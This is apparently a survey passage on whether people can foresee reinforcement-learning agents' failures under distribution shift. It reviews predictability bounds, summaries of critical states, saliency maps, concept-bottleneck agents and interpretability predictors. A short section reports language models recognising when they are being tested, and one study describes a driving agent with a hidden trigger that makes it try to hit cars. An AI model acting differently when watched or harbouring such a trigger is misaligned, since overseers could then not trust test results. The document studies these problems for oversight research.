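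Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients healthy as possible. Health also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which differ in ways nobody records. In training, the AI tried both treatments often enough to learn exactly how frequently each combination of blood pressure and health occurs. The last two columns of the table show what two possible world models predict if everyone's blood pressure is 1.

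| Kind of patient | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | What works at blood pressure 1, first model | What works at blood pressure 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| Share helped | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

In training, the AI comes to prefer B, which helps more patients. A hospital then wants to use it for people who also take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for kinds 1 and 4, so the two models agree about them. For the other three kinds, nobody has seen what either treatment does at the new blood pressure, and the two models make different predictions. An AI with the first model would continue to give B, and one with the second would switch to A.

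Both models fit everything the AI did in training. More training records would not help the observer choose between them, because in the example the observer already knows all the observable probabilities exactly.

### What the observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability. An AI is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can prove that it will not take at least one specific decision, whichever of the compatible world models it has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one. The medical AI has only two treatments to choose from, so the definitions coincide, and it meets neither.

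Their Theorem 1 gives an exact test for changes that fix a variable at a known value. To find out whether the AI might choose treatment A, the observer can reason as follows:

1. Take the patients who already had blood pressure 1 in training, and count how many each treatment helped.
2. Assume that B would help none of the other patients.
3. Assume that A would help all of them.
4. If B still helps more people in total, every compatible model favours B, and the AI will not choose A. Otherwise, the observer cannot exclude A.

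In the example, 40% of all patients had blood pressure 1 and were helped by B, and 20% had blood pressure 1 and were helped by A. Sixty percent had blood pressure 0. Under the two assumptions, B stays at 40% and A rises to 80%, so the observer can't exclude A. With the treatments reversed, A stays at 20% and B rises to 100%, so the observer can't exclude B either.

The size of the unobserved group matters a great deal. Let $p$ be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates of A and B among them. If the AI knows nothing else about a patient and the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out A exactly when

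$$pb>pa+(1-p),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad b-a>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Here $p=0.4$, so B's success rate would have to exceed A's by more than 1.5, which is impossible. With the actual rates of 1 and 0.5, the observer could predict the AI's choice only if more than two thirds of training patients had had blood pressure 1. If half or fewer had it, no success rates would make the choice predictable. This requirement is severe because the conditions people worry about at deployment are often rare or absent in training.

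### Assumptions that narrow or widen the range

The table below shows how the result changes with how much the observer knows. The preference gap is the share of patients that the AI expects one treatment to help minus the share it expects the other to help. Each entry is Bellot and colleagues' lower bound on this gap, given the AI's behaviour. A value above zero in the second column rules out A, and one above zero in the third rules out B. A value of −1 means the behaviour gives no information.

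| What the observer knows or assumes | B minus A, at least | A minus B, at least |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets blood pressure to 1, and the AI's model is exactly right about training | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the model's probabilities may be off by a distance of up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts healthy patients as healthy at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
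| The AI pursues a proxy with an unknown relation to health | −1 | −1 |
| The new patients are older, and 90% have blood pressure 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

None of these rows allows a prediction. The last row illustrates a general result, Theorem 3. If the AI learns only that the causes of some variable have changed, no record of its past behaviour can rule out any decision.

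The two rows about proxies describe agents like those in CoinRun. An observer can still infer something about the agent's choices if they know roughly how the proxy relates to the true goal, but nothing if they only suspect that there is a proxy.

If several variables will change at once, records from environments in which some of them have already changed narrow the range. Knowledge of causes also narrows it. Suppose the observer knows that, in the AI's model, patients who get blood pressure 1 from the drug respond to treatment just like those who had it anyway. The AI then expects B to help everyone and A to help half, so it will choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range also narrows under a weaker assumption, that this holds only among patients who share some third characteristic. But the observer has to get this knowledge from somewhere other than the AI's behaviour.

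These are limits on what an observer can prove when every compatible world model counts, however odd. Real agents may have regular habits that make some models much more likely than others, as Brown and Young's maze agents did. Other assumptions make the observer's task easier. They describe an AI that understands its training environment and always acts on that understanding, but an agent that has lost its competence may not be acting on any sensible model.

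The limits also apply only to behaviour under conditions the observer has already seen. Someone with a simulator can look for more informative moments or create new ones.

### Selecting the moments that matter

Nobody can watch an agent in every state, and most of what it does is uninformative. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people only critical states, where the agent's choice of action matters a great deal. For example, whether a self-driving car speeds up a little hardly matters on an empty motorway, but it matters a great deal when the vehicle in front brakes hard.

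They give two rules for finding them. One selects states where the policy's choice of action has low entropy, meaning that the agent strongly prefers one or a few actions. The other uses $Q(s,a)$, the agent's own estimate of its future return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A state is critical if the best action is better than the average action by more than some threshold $t$:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t,$$

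where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly certain of its action everywhere, which would make every state critical under the first rule. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with SAC, which rewards random behaviour wherever the choice makes little difference. They found the second rule more reliable in practice.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use a similar measure of importance:

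$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

The two measures can give different results. Suppose there are four actions. In one state, three of them are worth 10 and the last is worth 0. In another, only one is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states an importance of 10, because the worst action is worth 10 less than the best in each. Huang and colleagues' measure gives the first state 2.5 and the second 7.5, because a random action is more likely to go wrong in the second.

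HIGHLIGHTS runs 50 simulated games and keeps five 40-step clips around the most important states it finds. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps only the more important of the two. Without this comparison, the summary could consist of five nearly identical escapes from a ghost.

### What people learned from selected clips

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents that played Ms. Pac-Man after 200, 400 or 2,000 training games. The agents averaged about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent should play for them. They earned a small bonus for each correct choice.

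The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but a second experiment with 48 people found it for all three. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

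Clips from the beginning were most misleading for the pair that should have been easiest, the agents with 200 and 2,000 training games. The better agent apparently took more risks early on, which viewers mistook for poor play. Viewers' confidence was also a poor indicator of their accuracy. For one pair, they chose significantly more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

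Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to particular faults, using the game Pong. They showed most of their 72 participants a hand-built set of critical states with at most one error. People trusted the policy significantly less if it took a wrong action in one of these states. Their trust did not fall significantly if an important state was missing, as it would be for a policy that didn't recognise the danger. Even among people who had seen only correct critical states, almost half said they would take control in a situation similar to one the policy had just handled well.

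The main study used two policies trained to steer a car along a motorway. They performed about equally well on average, with the better policy crashing once every 700 time steps and the weaker one once every 640. But the weaker policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, ten random states or a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they were to take control in particular situations.

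People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one. The other two groups did not make this distinction. Answers to most of the direct questions about trust showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy, so it increased their trust overall as well as helping them judge which policy to trust more.

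Both studies asked people to judge agents under familiar conditions. Picking the better of two Pac-Man players on their training maze is a different task from predicting what a player would do in a new maze. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy whose critical states make no sense will fail outside its training distribution even if it performs well within it, but they leave the question open.

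Both rules rely on the agent's own estimates, which creates a further difficulty for goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun critic predicted much the same return whether or not a coin was visible. The rules are therefore unlikely to mark the moment when the agent runs past a coin as critical, and the summary would probably leave it out. Viewers would then have to notice a missing state, which was one of the faults that people in the Pong study were worst at detecting.

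### Creating situations that expose a weakness

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate new situations instead of selecting recorded ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Record 10,000 frames of the agent at work, with some random actions mixed in.
2. Train a second network to compress each frame into a short code and rebuild the frame from it. This training gives extra weight to details that affect the agent's choices, such as the ball in Pong, and favours rebuilt frames to which the agent reacts as it did to the originals.
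3. Choose a target, for example situations in which the agent expects a low return whatever it does.
4. Start from a random code and adjust it until the frame it produces meets the target.

If $x$ is the code and $g(x)$ the frame built from it, the fourth step minimises

$$E(x)=T\big(\pi(g(x))\big)+\alpha R(x).$$

$T$ measures how far the agent's response to the frame is from the target. $R$ penalizes codes unlike those of real frames. Without this penalty, the search tends to produce meaningless images that trigger the target response.

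The method revealed a flaw in an agent that played Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames in which the agent gave a high value to each action in turn. Many of the frames showed very little oxygen, even when the agent favoured an action other than going up. They concluded that the agent had not learned why it should surface. When they watched it play, they found that suffocation was its main cause of death. They acknowledge that someone could have found this in the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a handful of generated ones takes much less work.

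Rupprecht and colleagues' driving experiment comes closer to predicting failure under a distribution shift. They trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated situations in which the agent expected a low return. The situations included other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but in none was the car about to hit a person. They inferred that the agent did not understand the danger to pedestrians. When they moved it to a simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

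The prediction was correct, but the images are weaker evidence than this suggests. The network that generated them had learned from recordings in which people almost never stepped in front of the car, so it might have produced few such scenes for any agent, including one that would have braked. A comparison with an agent trained among careless pedestrians would have helped to show whether the agent or the network explained the lack of such scenes. The researchers had also designed both simulators, so they knew which danger to look for. Their 2019 paper reports no user study, and it is unclear whether someone without this knowledge would have noticed the missing pedestrians.

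Rebuilt frames can also lose information that the agent needs. When agents had to play from them, the Pong agent kept its score of 14, but the Q\*bert agent's score fell from 64 to 31.

### Taking the agent to unfamiliar places

A generated frame may show something that could never happen. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoid this by moving the agent through the environment with ordinary actions. A second policy, whose only purpose is to explore, takes over for part of each run:

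1. The agent acts in its training environment, and the program pauses it at a random moment.
2. The exploration policy takes over for a fixed number of steps and brings it to a state it would not normally visit.
3. The agent's own policy resumes and continues to the end of the episode.
4. People watch recordings of what it does from the unfamiliar state onwards.

Frost and colleagues call the recordings counterfactual because they show what the agent would do if it were somewhere else. The first three steps resemble the relay experiments, in which one trained agent took over from another partway through a run.

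If the environment works as it did in training and only the starting state changes, the recordings can show exactly what will happen at deployment, provided the exploration policy reaches the states in which the agent will start. Nobody knows these states in advance, so Frost and colleagues treat all reachable states as equally likely. A designer who knows more can direct the exploration towards more probable states. Someone again has to choose a distribution, even though the purpose is now to explain an agent rather than train it.

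The user study used a simple grid of four connected rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal. Exploration is generally hard to learn, so Frost and colleagues hand-coded the exploration policy to cover all reachable states evenly. Participants were recruited online, and each saw ten clips of one of three kinds. The random clips and the critical-state clips all showed the agent starting in its usual room, and the critical-state clips contained the states in which its choice of action had the lowest entropy. The third kind showed the agent acting after exploration.

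In the first task, the agent started in a different room, where it usually failed. Participants saw the beginning of an episode and three continuations, and had to pick the one the agent had produced. The other two came from hand-written policies, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way from the agent. In the second task, participants had to predict whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given position. Each participant answered ten questions on one of the tasks.

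| Clips shown | Picked the true behaviour | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| After exploration | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

On the first task, people who watched the exploration clips scored significantly higher than those who watched the other two kinds. But their score of 36% was barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and with ten people in the group, that difference means very little. On the second task, the groups did not differ significantly.

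The 4% is more striking than the 36% because people who were only guessing would have picked the true continuation about a third of the time. Those who saw random clips must have been drawn to a wrong answer. The clips misled them by repeatedly showing the agent reach its goal from the usual room and never showing the room where the test began. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Someone who assumed this would naturally pick the continuation in which the agent succeeds. Critical states misled people for much the same reason, since they came from the same successful runs.

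Viewers of the exploration clips seem to have lost this false impression without gaining an accurate one. That is surprising, because they saw several examples of the agent in the room where the test took place. Frost and colleagues point out that the participants probably had little experience with reinforcement learning and little time to study the clips. Some also expected the agent to do the same thing every time, although its policy was partly random. Developers who know the agent well might do better, but the study did not include any.

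The scores on the second task are even less impressive than they look. That task used two agents, each able to succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the questions covered all four. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, always answering "fail" would have been correct about 75% of the time, more often than any of the three groups was.

### Changes that exploration cannot reach

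Frost and colleagues tested only one kind of shift, but they explain which others they expect the method to cover:

| Change at deployment | Can exploration in training show the result? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts in a place that it could have reached in training | Yes |
| The agent starts in a place that it could not have reached | No |
| Part of a wall is missing, but the agent reacts as if it were still there | Probably |
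| Movement works differently everywhere | No |
| Movement works differently in a few places | Partly: people can see how the agent acts after the disturbance, but cannot predict the disturbance itself |

A tilted camera would be another gap, because no walk through the training environment produces a tilted image. CoinRun is a harder case, because the coin would stay next to the right wall wherever the exploration policy took the agent in a training level. An agent that pursues the coin and one that just goes right would head in the same direction from every starting point. The cheese in the corner presents the same problem. Someone has to change the level itself to expose these failures.

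The method is most useful when the training environment contains states where the agent would fail, but the agent is competent enough to avoid them. Many states have almost no weight in the training objective for this reason, like the side room in the example of the careful and careless policies. Exploration could take the careless agent into that room, where we would see it step into the shaft.

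### Newer user studies

Direct evidence on whether explanations help people predict behaviour under a distribution shift is still scarce. Several user studies from 2025 set related tasks.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about which tasks a team of agents would carry out. They did better with the paper's explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately. The paper attributes this to its explanations showing how the agents' tasks depended on one another and marking which features of the behaviour were uncertain. Marking uncertainty might also help with the overconfidence that Amir and Amir observed, though people can know that a team's behaviour varies without knowing how it would change under new conditions.

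*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. Participants also judged whether the explanations contained hallucinations, or statements made up by a language model. The study tested whether such errors make people's predictions worse. A fluent but false account of an agent's reasons could mislead people just as the clips of successful runs did.

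In other studies, people try to diagnose a failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them which features of the agent's surroundings had caused an unexpected action. Someone who can find the cause of one failure may be able to anticipate the next, but only if it has the same cause.

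The task in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is closer to the problem of distribution shift. The researchers built a driving agent that behaved normally until a particular event occurred, such as being in a certain lane next to another car. It then switched to a second policy, and in one version it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the switch. Eight used an interactive tool called ASQ-IT to query the agent's behaviour, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries. These groups are too small for a firm comparison of the tools, but the design is useful because it tests whether people can find the condition under which a competent agent turns harmful. However, the students knew there was a trigger to find, which people rarely know before deployment.

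### Agents that recognise a test

Some language models can tell that they may be under observation, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to their behaviour in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening. A model can suspect a test without acting differently, but Anthropic's examination of the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

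## Predicting failure from inside the agent

Developers can record every number in a neural network while it runs, so they can look for internal differences between two agents that behave alike in every available test. But it is hard to turn these millions of numbers into a statement about an agent that still holds when conditions change.

### Heatmaps of the agent's input

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the agent's input, with the brightest colours on the parts that most affect its choice. One common way of making it has three steps:

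1. Give the network an image $x$ and record its output $f(x)$, such as the probability of each action.
2. Blur one small region $i$ of the image and record the output for the altered image, $f(x_i)$.
3. Colour the region by how much the output changed, then do the same for the other regions.

The brightness of region $i$ is then

$$S_i(x)=\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert.$$

Suppose a Pong agent moves up with probability 0.9. If blurring the ball lowers this to 0.5, the ball will be bright on the saliency map, while the displayed score will be dark if blurring it changes nothing. Other versions measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel, or paint over a whole object with the background colour.

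In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues introduced a saliency-map method partly to check whether agents make decisions for the right reasons. If saliency maps could show this reliably, they would help people foresee failures, because an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason is likely to fail when that reason no longer applies.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 11 papers, in a pool of 90, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test. For example, one paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

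### Changing the game to test the claims

Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim so that an experiment can contradict it. The claim should state that a certain object is salient, that the agent has therefore learned to recognise something about it, and that this produces a certain behaviour. A researcher can then change the object in the game and see whether the saliency changes as the claim implies. They used a version of Atari that lets researchers set the state of the game directly, so the game itself draws the altered scenes. Blurring a patch of the screen instead produces an image that the game could never draw, and a network's response to such an image may be arbitrary.

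They tested three claims on agents trained with A2C:

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the map was indeed bright over the tunnel. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks or slid them sideways, the brightness did not simply move with the tunnel. It weakened when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right.
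- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the number, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random values. The agent earned less reward, by amounts that depended on the change, but the maps stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.
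- Enemies in Amidar seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak and inconsistent, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, it stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

The maps were partly right about the Amidar score. They suggested that the agent depended on the score, which it did not need, and changing the score did harm the agent's performance. But the maps did not show which changes would do the most damage. In the other two tests, people had inferred a general rule that did not exist.

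These experiments covered only one algorithm and two games, but the problem is general. A saliency map shows how an agent responds to small changes in one image. "The agent aims at tunnels" is a claim about many images, including ones with tunnels in new places, so the map alone cannot support it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which still need testing.

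### A driving agent that lost sight of the line

*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used heatmaps to study an agent under a distribution shift. The agent had learned to keep a car in its lane on one map of Duckietown, a small simulated town. The researchers then ran it on that map and nine others with different routes and scenery.

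They made the heatmaps by training a second network to hide as much of each image as possible without changing what the agent does. If $s$ is the image, $m$ the mask that the network produces and $\pi$ the agent's policy, training minimises the sum over recorded images of

$$\tfrac12\lVert\pi(m\odot s)-\pi(s)\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the change in the agent's action when it sees only the masked image $m\odot s$. The second penalises masks that leave too much visible, with strength $\alpha$. The paper calls the parts that stay visible the agent's attention.

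On the training map, the agent's attention was on the white line at the edge of the road and the yellow dashed line in the middle, much as a human driver would expect. On two of the new maps, the car had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake. The agent's attention gradually moved from the white line to the lake and the grass, and the car got stuck.

This describes the failure well, but only after it had happened. The heatmaps from the training map looked sensible and gave no obvious warning. The second network learned from recordings of the trained agent, so its masks may be less accurate in unfamiliar scenery. However, on nine of the ten maps, the agent earned more when it saw only the masked images than when it saw everything, which suggests that the masks were still useful there and that the scenery was distracting the agent.

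Shi and colleagues came closer to prediction by comparing three algorithms. They measured how much of the two lines and how much of the background each agent attended to on the training map. SAC and TD3 attended to nearly all of the lines but also to a large amount of background. PPO ignored most of the background and drove better on every map. A measurement made under familiar conditions therefore matched the ranking under new ones. But with only three algorithms and an explanation worked out afterwards, this is a hypothesis that still needs testing on other agents.

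### Deciding through named quantities

Designers can avoid having to interpret a network's inner workings by building the agent so that its decisions pass through quantities people already understand. This design is called a concept bottleneck. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for Atari games. The agents choose an action in three stages:

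1. An object detector turns the image into a list of objects, with properties such as type, position and size.
2. Formulas written by people calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds.
3. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about these quantities, selects the action.

Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, so the researchers first trained a small neural network for the third stage and then converted it into a tree. In the game Skiing, for example, one branch steers right when the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Across nine games, the agents generally scored about as well as, or better than, ordinary PPO agents that learned from pixels.

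The tree for Pong showed that the agent mostly ignored the ball and chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The game also draws the ball with a flicker, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

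If the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, they should fail when they could not see it. The researchers tested this by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. They also trained new agents with the opponent removed from the list of objects, so that these agents could not use it. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Score in normal Pong | With the opponent invisible |
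|---|---|---|
| PPO, learning from pixels | 16.4 | No better than random play |
| Concept agent | 17.2 | No better than random play |
| Concept agent with the opponent removed from its concepts | 17.5 | Can still play |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

The researchers also tried an opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball, the same change that made Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent fail. Removing the opponent from the concepts did not hurt the agent's performance in the normal game, because an agent can win by playing steep shots that are hard to reach, even if it can't see its opponent.

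People need this kind of explanation before they deploy an agent. The tree revealed a specific weakness that made it possible to predict a specific failure, which a test then confirmed. Heatmaps of the ordinary agents had not exposed the problem, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for an agent that plays Pong properly. A heatmap can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent uses it as a substitute for the ball.

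The explanation came from the concept agent's tree, but it also applied to the PPO agents, which had learned the same shortcut from pixels. The shortcut was a feature of the game, available to any agent trained on it. An inspectable agent could therefore be an easy way to find weaknesses in a training environment, even if designers intend to deploy another kind. It would miss any shortcut that depends on details outside its concepts, such as a pattern in the background.

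People have to supply those concepts. In these experiments, object positions came from the console's memory, which is far more accurate than any reading of a camera image. When the researchers simulated a poorer detector that missed 5% of objects and misjudged positions by a few pixels, only the agents for Kangaroo did noticeably worse. But the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man do not fit into a list of objects, and the researchers leave such cases for later work. Someone also has to recognise the fault, and a reader who didn't know the aim of Pong might have thought it reasonable to follow the other paddle.

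Correcting an agent through its concepts can also go wrong. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance to the flags, to encourage the agent to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between them instead, so the researchers had to add another reward for speed.

### Tracing failures to learned features

Most agents have no named concepts, so people have to look for something similar in the trained network. Hilton and colleagues did this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) for a PPO agent trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps. They concentrated on the third of the agent's five image-processing layers, which contains many grids of numbers, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. They combined these grids into a smaller set of features, looked at the image patches that activated each feature most strongly, and named the features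 accordingly, for example "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle". They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate of the chance of finishing the level.

The agent failed in about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air, and the agent had no memory of where the buzzsaw was. They also found harmless mistakes. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook it for a coin.

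To check their reading of the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard at a time. If they had named the features correctly, the agent should begin to die from that hazard and no other. They ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
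|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The edits had almost exactly the intended effects. The one side effect, more deaths from enemies moving right, is easy to explain because enemies can change direction. But the edits did not blind the agent completely. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent died from them in 32.2% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. An accurate list of features can therefore omit some of what the agent uses.

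This experiment used an agent's internals to predict what a changed agent would do in familiar levels. Under distribution shift, the agent stays the same and the levels change. The "coin" feature shows why success at the first kind of prediction does not guarantee success at the second. Because the coin never moved in training, the image patches that activated the feature could not show whether the network responds to the coin, its surroundings or the combination of the two. The false coin in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the critic that Langosco and colleagues examined seemed to ignore the coin altogether.

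Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on different numbers of levels. Two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense, meaning that the features consistently picked out the same objects and affected the critic in a reasonable way. The table shows their judgements, averaged over two agents for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features that made sense |
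|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each one, using irrelevant background objects. Based on such results, the researchers propose that agents develop understandable features when training is too varied for memorising to work. They call this "highly unproven", and their judgements of which features were understandable were subjective. If they are right, the agents most likely to fail in new levels are the hardest to explain, although a lack of understandable features could itself be a warning.

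An agent can have interpretable features for buzzsaws and enemies and still run past a coin that has been moved, so interpretable features don't prove that an agent is safe.

### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs by examining it only on familiar ones. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

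| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Training, as a string to accept |
| `((()` | No | No | Training, as a string to reject |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Only in the test on new data |

All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they gave different answers when tested on 1,000 strings of the third kind. Sixty-six networks accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%, in line with the nesting rule. Another 18 used only the first bracket. Many of the rest fell somewhere in between. The networks differed only in size, a training setting called weight decay, their random starting parameters and the order of the training data.

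Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how much weight it gives to each position in its input. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions, which is the information the nesting rule needs. When they found such a head using familiar strings, they predicted that the network would apply the nesting rule to new strings.

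The prediction was mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head.

They also tested the predictors on networks not used to fit them. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

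| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Size and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best forecast. For networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but evidence from inside the network kept much of its predictive value. This is encouraging because designers of a new kind of agent face a situation more like the second case.

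The evidence from a second task is weaker. The researchers examined 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions, again with two rules that agreed on all the training sentences. Of the models with the relevant kind of head, 76% followed the rule based on grammatical structure, and 85% of the models that followed this rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the grammatical rule, so predicting that rule for every model would have been right about 67% of the time. Predicting from whether a model has the head raises this only to about 72%.

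### Signs that are not causes

To find out whether the heads produced the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly. For one type of head, the networks then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. For the other, more common type, they followed it more, so these heads had been counteracting the rule even though they indicated its presence. In the language models, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference.

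A pattern inside a network can help predict failure without causing it, just as a symptom can help a doctor diagnose a disease. But a forecast based on a correlation depends on the new network resembling the ones where the correlation was observed. Knowledge of causes might carry over more reliably, and Li and colleagues mention two studies in which it helped. Jing Huang and coauthors (2025) found that internal features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors on new data better than other features did. Gurnee and coauthors (2026) used attention patterns to propose a specific way a model could fail, and confirmed it by constructing a kind of visual illusion.

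Causal experiments can also mislead under distribution shift. Spreading attention evenly lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it had large effects on new strings. Someone who ran the experiment only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention heads hardly mattered.

None of these networks was a reinforcement learning agent. They handled each input separately, so a mistake could not lead them into increasingly unfamiliar situations. The method also required a large population of networks whose behaviour on new data the researchers already knew. To apply it to CoinRun, designers would have to train many agents, test them with the coin in new places, and look for an internal sign that separates agents that follow the coin from those that head to the right. But designers who can move the coin can also test the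 agent they care about directly. The method would be more useful where testing the final agent is dangerous or expensive but designers can learn from similar, cheaper agents.

### Asking the agent

An agent that uses language could tell people facts it knows that would let them foresee a failure, but they would need some reason to believe it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether training can provide that reason when some of the agent's answers concern things people can't observe.

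The paper distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which give what the agent considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. The paper proves that the two properties coincide for an agent with enough capability and information, so rewarding correct answers seems a natural way to train honesty.

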